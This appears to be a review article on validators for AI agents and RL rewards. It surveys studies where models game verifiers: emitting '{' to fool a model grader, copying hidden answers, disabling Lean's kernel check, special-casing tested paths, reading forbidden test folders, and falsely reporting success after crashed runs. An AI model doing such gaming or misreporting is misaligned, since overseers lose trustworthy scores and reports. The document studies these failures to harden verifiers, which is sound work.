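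| Maximize the reward, names of public criteria disclosed | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Pursue only the reward and do not solve the task | −0.027 | −0.083 |

Agents that tried to maximize the reward gained almost nothing and built worse models. Disclosing the names of the criteria made little difference, but the patterns behind them stayed hidden, so the comparison does not measure how much protection comes from hiding the detectors.

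The red team lost on both counts, but it was a weak attacker because the models mostly did the work they had been told not to do. Its test quality was 0.664, higher than the average of about 0.51 that the same two models reached when they honestly tried to solve the tasks in a single attempt.

In a wider comparison of four models on the ten tasks, the red team did gain an uncaught reward advantage in 10 of the 40 model-task pairs. The advantage averaged 0.032 in those pairs, and test quality was lower in every one. Each pair had few episodes, so some of these advantages may be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to approve an agent on process reward alone.

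According to Tsymbalov and colleagues, the validators "prevented every deployment-critical failure mode". In the 120 matched red-team episodes, however, no agent attempted a forbidden action, tried to reach private data or tampered with the protected copies. The episodes therefore provide no basis for estimating how many such attempts the environment would block. Tasks with planted shortcuts would give agents an opportunity to cheat.

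All of these attacks were prompts given to models that had not trained on the reward, and the reward seems to have had little effect on their behavior. In a separate experiment with one model and five tasks, Tsymbalov and colleagues tried 15 sets of reward weights, including some that counted only performance, only planning or only code. Average test quality stayed between 0.496 and 0.550, with no clear difference from the standard weights. A policy trained on the reward would respond to the weights much more strongly. The stress tests therefore support GRACE-DS as a way to evaluate existing agents, but provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer trained on its reward.

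### Matching words or tracing sources

Validators that search for patterns can also raise false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other AI agents, scans files, model calls and logs for signs that an agent has seen privileged material. Across seven tasks, the scan produced 348 hits, and human readers found no real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they invented.

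*AppSci-Bench* uses a deliberately oversensitive scan because a person reads every hit, so a false alarm wastes only that person's reading time. In GRACE-DS, a false alarm about a critical error would set the reward to zero, which during training would discourage the harmless code that matched the pattern.

A rule based on names can also miss real leaks. Bao and colleagues compared a list of forbidden column names with a validator that traces where each column comes from. Both detected leakage in all ten runs with the original names. When the researchers renamed the columns, for example from "length of stay" to "severity index", the list detected none of the leaks, while the tracing validator still detected all ten.

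The tracing validator marks each original column 1 if it is available at the time of prediction and 0 if it is not. A column that the agent calculates from others gets the lowest mark among its sources. If the agent combines age (1) and length of stay (0) into a "risk score", the result gets 0 and fails, whatever its name. A calculated column with no declared sources also fails.

The validator made no errors on 90 labeled cases, including disguised names and combined columns. But it relies on what the agent declares, so an agent could pass by listing false sources. Clinical experts have not yet checked the availability marks.

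Bao and colleagues keep the results of their checks separate. Work with a leak fails no matter how many other checks it passes, and they do not use the share of passed checks as a target. They argue that a single validity score would recreate the incentive they are studying.

### Is it the experiment it claims to be?

An agent that carries out a whole research project can use permitted data and still run a different experiment from the one in its report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much information a checker needs to catch faults in method. A language model checked for leakage in projects by AI-scientist systems, which run experiments and write papers about them. Given only the paper, it flagged 47% of the projects with leakage and 56% of those without, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 83% of the projects with leakage and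 22% of those without.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, a system for checking whether an agent has faithfully reproduced a published experiment. It starts from a contract that lists the original paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods and expected results. In the contract for DPR, a neural method for finding passages that answer a question, DPR must beat the keyword method BM25, and an answer should appear among its first 20 passages for 73% to 80% of questions.

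In eight steps, an agent reads the contract, finds data and reference code, runs the experiment and writes a report. It does a small trial run before the main one. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process fewer examples at a time but not to shrink the images, because shrinking them would change the experiment.

ABE-Ralph then applies three checks. The algorithms in the paper's appendix are much simpler than the definitions in its main text.

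| Check | Definition | Listed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The results are close to the published ones and favor the same method | Look for the names of the datasets and method in the results file |
| Meaning | The code, logs and results agree with the paper's hypotheses | Ask a language model to review the report against the claims |
| Code | The program has the same structure as the reference method | Search the main program for the required modules |

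In the listed decision procedure, the result of the numbers check does not affect the verdict. A missing results file can lower the verdict from fully to partly met, and a missing module fails the run. Otherwise the verdict comes from the language model that read the report, which is a weak basis if reading a report reveals as little about other faults as it did about leakage. The code check could also pass a program that defines a required module but never uses it.

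### What ABE-Ralph found

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 30 reproductions of well-known machine-learning methods. They classed 13 as clean and found at least one of five kinds of failure in the other 17.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The agent queued the comparison methods but never ran them |
| Experimental setup changed | 6 | The agent trained a model from scratch when the experiment required a pretrained one |
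| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | An image model lost to older networks after training on little data |
| Results stored under unexpected names | 2 | The file contained "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |
| Experiment incomplete | 16 | A required dataset was missing from the results |

The most serious case involves PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. All nine runs on simulated robots that need continuous control crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task with only discrete actions.

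Yu and colleagues call all five failures "methodological hallucinations" and describe them as deceptive shortcuts, which is too broad. An unexpected name in a file is a formatting problem. An incomplete experiment may have exceeded its budget, which for DPR was 18 hours on a laptop's graphics processor. A reversed conclusion may be an accurate result at that scale, and is misleading only if the agent presents it as a test of the original claim.

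Counting only missing methods and changed setups leaves 11 of the 30 runs, and some of these are doubtful. In one, the agent ran the method, but training was unstable and the expected improvement did not appear. In another, the paper's accounts of the fault differ. The main text describes an agent that replaced a broken text generator with a lookup of exact matches, while the appendix describes a generator that answered from memory when retrieval failed.

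Yu and colleagues do not compare ABE-Ralph's verdicts with independent human labels, so its rates of missed faults and false alarms are unknown. The 13 clean runs passed its checks but may still contain faults the checks cannot detect.

An ablation experiment removed each check in turn by deleting the related instructions from the agent's prompts, such as the instruction to look for reference code. The average score for the reproductions was 44.2 with all the checks, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numbers check, 5.5 without the meaning check and 1.6 without the code check. These drops measure how much the guidance improved the agent's work, not how many faults each check catches.

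The agents in all 17 flagged runs had worked from a contract, so the contracts did not prevent the failures. In *LeakBench*, by contrast, a single instruction stopped two current agents from using leaking columns. This may be because an agent can leave out a column without extra work, whereas following a contract in full may require more computing time than the agent has.

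## What rule-based validators miss

A rule-based validator checks only the conditions its designers wrote. It can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form, or accept work that meets the wording of a task but not its purpose. It can also pass a result because it does not check how the agent obtained it, or verify a different claim from the one its users care about.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

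A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker that marks 45° wrong because the known answer is π/4. They studied outcome verifiers, which are programs that compare a model's final answer with the known one. Rules about method can fail in the same way, as when ABE-Ralph's checker looked for "accuracy" and the results file contained "acc".

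Huang and colleagues tested three common checkers on a strong model's solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. GPT-4o labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

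| Checker | Mathematics, average | Hardest mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's main figure, an average recall of 86%, matches only the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers interpret the formulas and do better, but they still rejected about half of the correct science answers. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex problems that only those models can solve.

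### Replacing the rule with a model

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid checker that uses a small language model to recheck every answer the Hugging Face rules reject. Reducing wrongful rejections improved training. A 7B policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

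They then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it a better checker by the usual tests, with precision rising from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62% on answers the rules had rejected.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the fine-tuned model as a verifier and compared the training reward with an oracle reward. At each checkpoint, they computed the oracle reward by having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems against the known answers. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations, then the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long stretch of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted.

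The table shows the best checkpoint from each run, so it leaves out the later collapse. General-verifier is another small model that its developers fine-tuned to check answers. The first two columns show average scores over the six benchmarks for policies trained on two different problem sets, and the third shows scores on a test of graduate-level science.

| Checker used in training | DeepscaleR problems | Skywork-OR1 problems | Science problems |
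|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then the team's fine-tuned model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The rules did not protect against the exploit, because the hybrid accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it. When the rules reject "{", the answer goes to the model, which may accept it. A hybrid therefore has the false positives of both.

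Huang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a checker can make it easier to hack, but their results are mixed, since only one of the three fine-tuned checkers led to a collapse. Of the other two, General-verifier beat the rules on all three training sets. xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training.

The original small model may also have been less safe than it looked. In a separate test, it accepted meaningless symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find this exploit.

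Better accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor reason to replace rules with a model. The rules' errors were mostly wrongful rejections, which a policy cannot exploit to raise its reward. When the rejections follow a simple pattern, such as degrees instead of radians, designers can add a conversion or specify the form of the answer. When answers vary too much for that, as in general science, a model is harder to avoid. Comparing its verdicts with an oracle's during training can show when the policy has begun to exploit the model.

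### Lists in place of a general rule

A rule-based validator can also be too lenient because it checks an answer only against the given examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels.

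In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier runs the submitted rule on the trains and checks that it selects all the eastbound ones and no others. The rule "train 0 is eastbound" also passes, although it only repeats the label.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and run the model's answer again. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, while the colors and other properties stay the same. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because the new puzzle has no train 0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning is private.

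Models from 2025 and earlier were given 1,000 puzzles. The table covers the hardest 250. Adding the first two columns gives the score each model would have received from the original verifier.

| Model | General rule | Shortcut | Original verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
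| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original verifier would have ranked GPT-5 Nano first, although it found a general rule for only 3% of these puzzles.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as systematic in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). None of the models they class as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, but neither did three they class as RLVR models: Olmo 3 32B, Olmo 3 7B and GPT-5 Mini at low effort. GPT-5 Nano alone produced 368 of the study's 500 shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A more useful comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which took no shortcuts across the 1,000 puzzles, and Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same kind of training and took 13.

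A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the verifier can cause the behavior. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the check on renamed puzzles. The first copy's scores on the two checks diverged around step 250, and by the end its score on the original check was about 3.5 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero, as expected when lists earn no reward.

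Banning answers that name trains directly would be simpler, but it would miss disguised lists, such as GPT-5's rule that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Renaming the trains and cars exposes both kinds of list. However, it keeps the cars' properties, so an answer could still describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colors and lengths. Such an answer would pass the renaming test and fail only on new trains.

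### An honest file and a copied one

In one task from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent must group a telecom company's noisy billing records by customer. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of run that earned the same reward. In one, the agent built a matching program from the records, while in the other it obtained a public copy of the hidden answers and converted them to the required format.

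The copied file passed all ten tests because its contents were correct. The agent did not tamper with the scorer, which ran in a separate environment. Better tests of the file would not solve the problem, because a verifier that checks only the file has to give two identical files the same verdict, however the agents produced them. A perfect match with the answers might look suspicious, but an excellent honest solution would match too, and a cheating agent could add a few errors.

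BenchShield records how the reward was produced as well as the result. It logs events at points the evaluation system controls, including what the agent could see, which protected files it changed, what it submitted to the scorer and where the score came from. Coded rules check these events in order. For example, one rule requires hidden material to stay hidden from the agent, and another prevents a scorer crash from counting as a pass.

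The log alone is not enough to show that a download was a violation, because the billing task allows network access. Someone has to recognize that the downloaded file contained the answers. BenchShield assigns such questions to language-model auditors, each of which sees only the relevant part of the evidence. Their labels can flag a run but cannot change the logged events.

The order of events matters because agents often cheat only after doing legitimate work. In the runs where human annotators confirmed reward hacking, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through. (They found it in 314 of 456 runs, but this is not a base rate, because the team selected the runs and some contain deliberately elicited exploits.)

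Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs. Its correct verdicts distinguish a task that has a loophole from a run in which the agent used it.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no loophole used or exposed | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, loophole available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was correct in 96% of its 126 verdicts. Counting the undecided runs as failures lowers the figure to 84%. It did not certify any exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents. The exploit runs were replays of known cases, so the test does not measure how well BenchShield would handle new ones.

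A language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the task result was right 36% of the time. Zheng and colleagues use this to show the value of the extra records, but the comparison overstates that value. The agents were honest in 84 of the 144 runs, so a detector that always answered "honest" would have scored 58%. A better transcript reader might close much of the gap, though it would still lack facts missing from the transcript, such as which files the scorer actually used.

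Blocking network access would have prevented the copying in this task, but across the team's wider collection of tasks it would have removed only about 2% of the exposure to exploits, because most exploits were local. Recording the path covers more cases but costs more. The coded checks run in under two minutes without a model, while the full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

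Proof checkers are the strictest process validators. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. It rejects any step without a valid derivation, however plausible, so the fluent but wrong arguments that fool a PRM do not pass.

This guarantee holds only if the kernel runs. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent in another Terminal-Bench 3 run had submitted a Lean file with a setting that disabled the kernel's check. The scorer rebuilt the project from that file and gave the invalid proof full marks.

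Even a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog for mathematicians, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any proof of it.

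A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed the checker could easily assume so.

The checking of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people examine this gap in practice. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in a day. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certification answers four questions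 that Xena had set out for any such proof.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched its theorem to a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
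| Is the proof valid? | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export |

A proof's own files could redefine a symbol and change what a familiar-looking theorem means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends first writing the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement, including every definition the statement depends on. Comparator also exports the proof and checks it outside the environment that built it, so a setting in the submitted file cannot switch off the check.

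Comparator also limits the axioms (assumptions) that a proof may use. Lean lets authors declare new axioms and treats an unfinished proof as an axiom, so a theorem can appear proved when it rests on an unproved claim. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently reached the same result and also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

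### Reading the statement

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are known zeros.

The exclusion of 1 has a less obvious reason. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report that the first version of the statement omitted this exclusion and that two readers noticed. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be nonzero, so the exclusion changes nothing, but nobody could have known that from the kernel's check of a proof.

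Excluding too many numbers from the statement would be worse. If it covered only numbers with a real part above 1, it would be easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Every checker would accept the proof, and only a person reading the statement would notice that it was not the Riemann hypothesis.

The checkers themselves can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have been effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. One remedy is to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Another is con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that compiles and runs it works correctly. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann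 con leche*, 2026). The agent that disabled the kernel's check is not a clear counterexample, since it used an existing setting instead of a bug.

Proof checkers can fail on valid work too, but they can report the reason. In Sutherland's tests, older versions of two checkers did not support one construction in the proof and returned no verdict. A third reached its step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when he raised the limit. If an answer checker could likewise return "cannot decide" for 45°, a designer could send the answer for review or leave it out of training instead of penalizing it.

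Reading the statement is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as the one in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, but little evidence against definitions that make it too weak.

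## Testing a validator by attack and by independent evaluation

Developers can look for a validator's faults before a policy learns to exploit them. The easiest way is to run scripted agents whose correct scores are known in advance. If an agent that follows every rule loses marks, or one that ignores the task gains them, the validator or the tasks contain a fault.

### Scripted agents

*Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) applies this test to six environments with 321 public tasks from Indian payments, tax, forms, travel and customer support. Coded rules grade each task by recalculating the result from simulated data. Every environment has a reference agent that should score 1.00, and agents that read nothing should solve at most 25% of tasks. On the 50 payment tasks, an agent that submitted an empty answer and one that always refused both solved none, and one that always gave the most common answer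 solved two.

The public tasks on India's goods and services tax do not meet this standard. A careless scripted agent that reads everything but makes two slips scores 80% on them. The grader may be marking its answers correctly, since a slip does no harm on a task that doesn't require the affected step. But the tasks then do little to distinguish careful from careless work. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 42 of the 50, only two more than the scripted agent. According to Bathla, the 25% limit holds only on a private set of tasks, for which the paper gives no scores.

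A perfect score for the reference agent shows only that the grader accepts one solution to each task. The grader could still reject other valid solutions, and the score would not reveal a rule implemented incorrectly in both the script and the grader. After releasing the first versions, Bathla corrected errors in the graders and tasks, which raised the totals of three Claude models by 28 to 51 tasks. One known fault remains in the payment tasks, where the grader treats details as missing if an agent nests them one level too deep. The instructions did not rule out this nesting, and accepting it would raise Haiku's score from 26 to 32 out of 50.

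### Altered solutions

A finer test takes a correct solution and changes it in ways that should or should not affect the verdict, as the rewording test did for PRMs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference sequence. Identifiers must match exactly, a language model judges free text, and the actions must follow the required order and timing. The team altered the reference sequences in ways known to keep or destroy their validity, then checked that the verdicts matched.

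Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the behavior their designers anticipate, so they also labeled 450 runs by real agents. The verifier's verdicts matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. The verdicts of a language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt matched 72% of the labels, and 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

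When the team used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, the policy still learned to exploit it. In search tasks, which require only a final answer, the policy sent messages full of increasingly complex code and no answer, and the verifier's language model accepted them. Adding a general check on message style stopped this. Labeled runs from ordinary agents are unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because nothing leads an agent to write these messages until training rewards them.

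The verifier can also be too strict. It accepts only one set of changes for each task, so an agent fails if it sends the correct message through a different messaging app from the one in the reference.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means automatically generating many faulty inputs to see what a program accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately buggy verifiers for mathematical answers, tool calls and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. The buggy verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong responses, and the strict ones accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about verifiers in real use, because Ray chose both the bugs and the inputs that trigger them.

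Adding the checks one at a time is more informative because it shows which ones matter. For tool calls, Ray started with a verifier that checked only for the required fields.

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing except the call itself | 0 |

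For mathematical answers, adding a check for contradictions removed no errors, and the validator still accepted 28 of 120 wrong answers. Either an earlier check already caught the contradictions or the test inputs did not exercise the new check.

Ray also ran some of the inputs through existing tools. jsonschema rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. math-verify accepted 10 of 60 responses labeled wrong. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the task requires.

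In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search found an exploit in the buggy mathematics verifier within two attempts. Random choice would do as well if about three quarters of the available responses were exploits, so the result does not show how quickly a language model would find an exploit. Like the selection-error audits, fuzzing covers only the kinds of response its designers include.

### Attacks on real tasks

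A language model can attack a validator with less guidance. Rajan (2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*) asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 issues in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the issues. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs.

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference affects a case the issue describes |
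|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, because a patch can differ from the reference elsewhere and still be valid. The tests were the same in every row, so the rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. A stronger attacker may succeed where a weak one finds nothing.

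Comparing patches with the reference fix made a large difference to the results. When the attacker was asked for a fake solution and could not see that fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the same as the fix.

A validator may have an exploit that models don't use. To see whether models do exploit validators, Rajan examined 873 runs from a coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different result from the reference on a case the issue describes. After a language model reviewed these differences, 6.9% of the 873 runs counted as wrong fixes. One of them contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks.

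On the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%. Rajan calls this a lower bound and notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models, runs and standards of proof, and their results differ so much that neither figure is a reliable estimate of the benchmark's error rate.

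Scientific tasks often ask for numbers instead of code. For 40 such tasks, Rajan damaged the reference outputs in known ways, for example by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the optimum were replaced with "not a number". An agent given an hour per task to attack the graders failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders. A grader that resists attack may therefore still measure accuracy poorly.

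### Attack and repair

Blocking an exploit is useful only if the validator still accepts good work. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits it had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it even though it was correct. Another model judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits, and 30 of its 61 claims that could be checked by running the code were wrong. In one run, it reported that 7 of 8 tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

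*Multi-step SWE* tested its own verifiers by attacking them. After every successful attack, the developers added a check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solutions. The attacks fell into four classes: tampering with the grader, memorizing expected outputs, handing the work to existing software, and satisfying a check without doing the work.

In one cryptography task, the attack stored its results and returned them when the timing test repeated an input. Its apparent speedup was 194 times, compared with 38 for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call. Each step also includes cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged gets no reward. Passing both tests shows that the verifier blocks the known attack and still accepts at least one good solution.

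Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automate this process and measure how well the repairs hold against new attackers. Their method works as follows:

1. A program moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies in only the files needed for grading.
2. An AI agent called the hacker, which can read the verifier's code, has three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
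3. If it succeeds, a second agent, the fixer, changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
4. A reviewer checks that the repair has not changed the task. Stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and an agent that has not seen the verifier must be able to solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds in total.

GPT-5.6 Luna did the hacking and fixing on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Three stronger models then attacked the results. The table gives their success rates per attempt.

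| Attacker | Verifier code hidden, before and after | Verifier code visible, before and after | Honest attempts that passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5%, 7.8% | 82.4%, 49.3% | 90.5%, 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9%, 12.1% | 99.3%, 63.1% | 93.1%, 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2%, 8.2% | 83.3%, 40.2% | 80.7%, 79.1% |

The repairs blocked most attacks by models that could not see the verifier's code, and they barely affected honest work. They were much less effective when the code was visible. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 still exploited 71.6% of the tasks at least once. As with the hidden checklist in GRACE-DS, hiding the code may offer less protection during training, but Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired verifiers.

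Moving the verifier to a separate environment cut Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% when the code was hidden, but only from 99.3% to 96.1% when it was visible. Most of the progress against attackers who could see the code came from repeated repairs.

Repeating the attack after each repair also worked better than collecting attacks first and repairing once. With the same safeguards for honest work, a single repair left Opus 5 with 83.3% success when the code was visible, compared with 63.1% after the full process. (The main text compares the full process with a 72.5% version, but that one had no safeguards and let only 83.0% of honest attempts pass.)

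Without any of the safeguards, the full process reduced honest success to 71.2%. In an image-classification task, one proposed repair passed all 11 stored solutions but left a file off the list of files to copy. A newly written solution needed that file and failed, so the process rejected the repair and the fixer added the file.

Results were weaker on SETA, a set of 155 automatically generated terminal tasks. Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attacks with the code hidden, and the share of Gemini's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of that drop may be valid work wrongly rejected. It may also include flawed work that the original verifier accepted, because Zeng and colleagues counted every passing attempt without checking whether the work was correct.

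### Planted shortcuts

A validator may still have a flaw even if an attacker finds none. Planting a known flaw removes this uncertainty and lets researchers measure how often agents exploit it. This method tests the agents more than the validator, although runs with known exploits can also be used to test a detector.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to a collection of text games. Depending on the game, the files contain the answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions. A program raises a flag when an agent opens the answer or uses the bug, so no judge has to interpret the run.

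Twelve models used shortcuts in an average of 17.2% of trajectories across four kinds of shortcut, with three games per trajectory. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. A model's rate on one shortcut poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden answer but exploited a bug in 40% of the trajectories where one was available. In separate experiments, most models hacked more as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

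*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the idea to 89 realistic terminal tasks. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and a monitor flags every access to those files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs without a warning, 15.9% when given a vague instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts, and none when told not to read the folder. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the vague instruction raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, while telling it not to read the folder lowered the rate to 16.3%.

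The researchers call these rates lower bounds on reward hacking because the monitor cannot detect exploits they did not plant. That is reasonable when the agent knows the files are off limits, but without a warning, some flags may be harmless. The researchers say a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only describes the contents. In one unwarned run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its report and offered to redo the work without them.

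*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in the data. Agents build prediction models and try to raise their score on a public test set, while the researchers keep a second test set hidden. In the first task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appear in the training data and the public test set. An agent can score well by looking up an entity's other results, but this fails on the hidden set, where all the entities are new. The second task contains near-duplicate rows. In the third, the labels are random, so no honest method can beat 50%.

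On average, two language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared entities, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with random labels. An instruction warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, as its rate fell 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose 8.3 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

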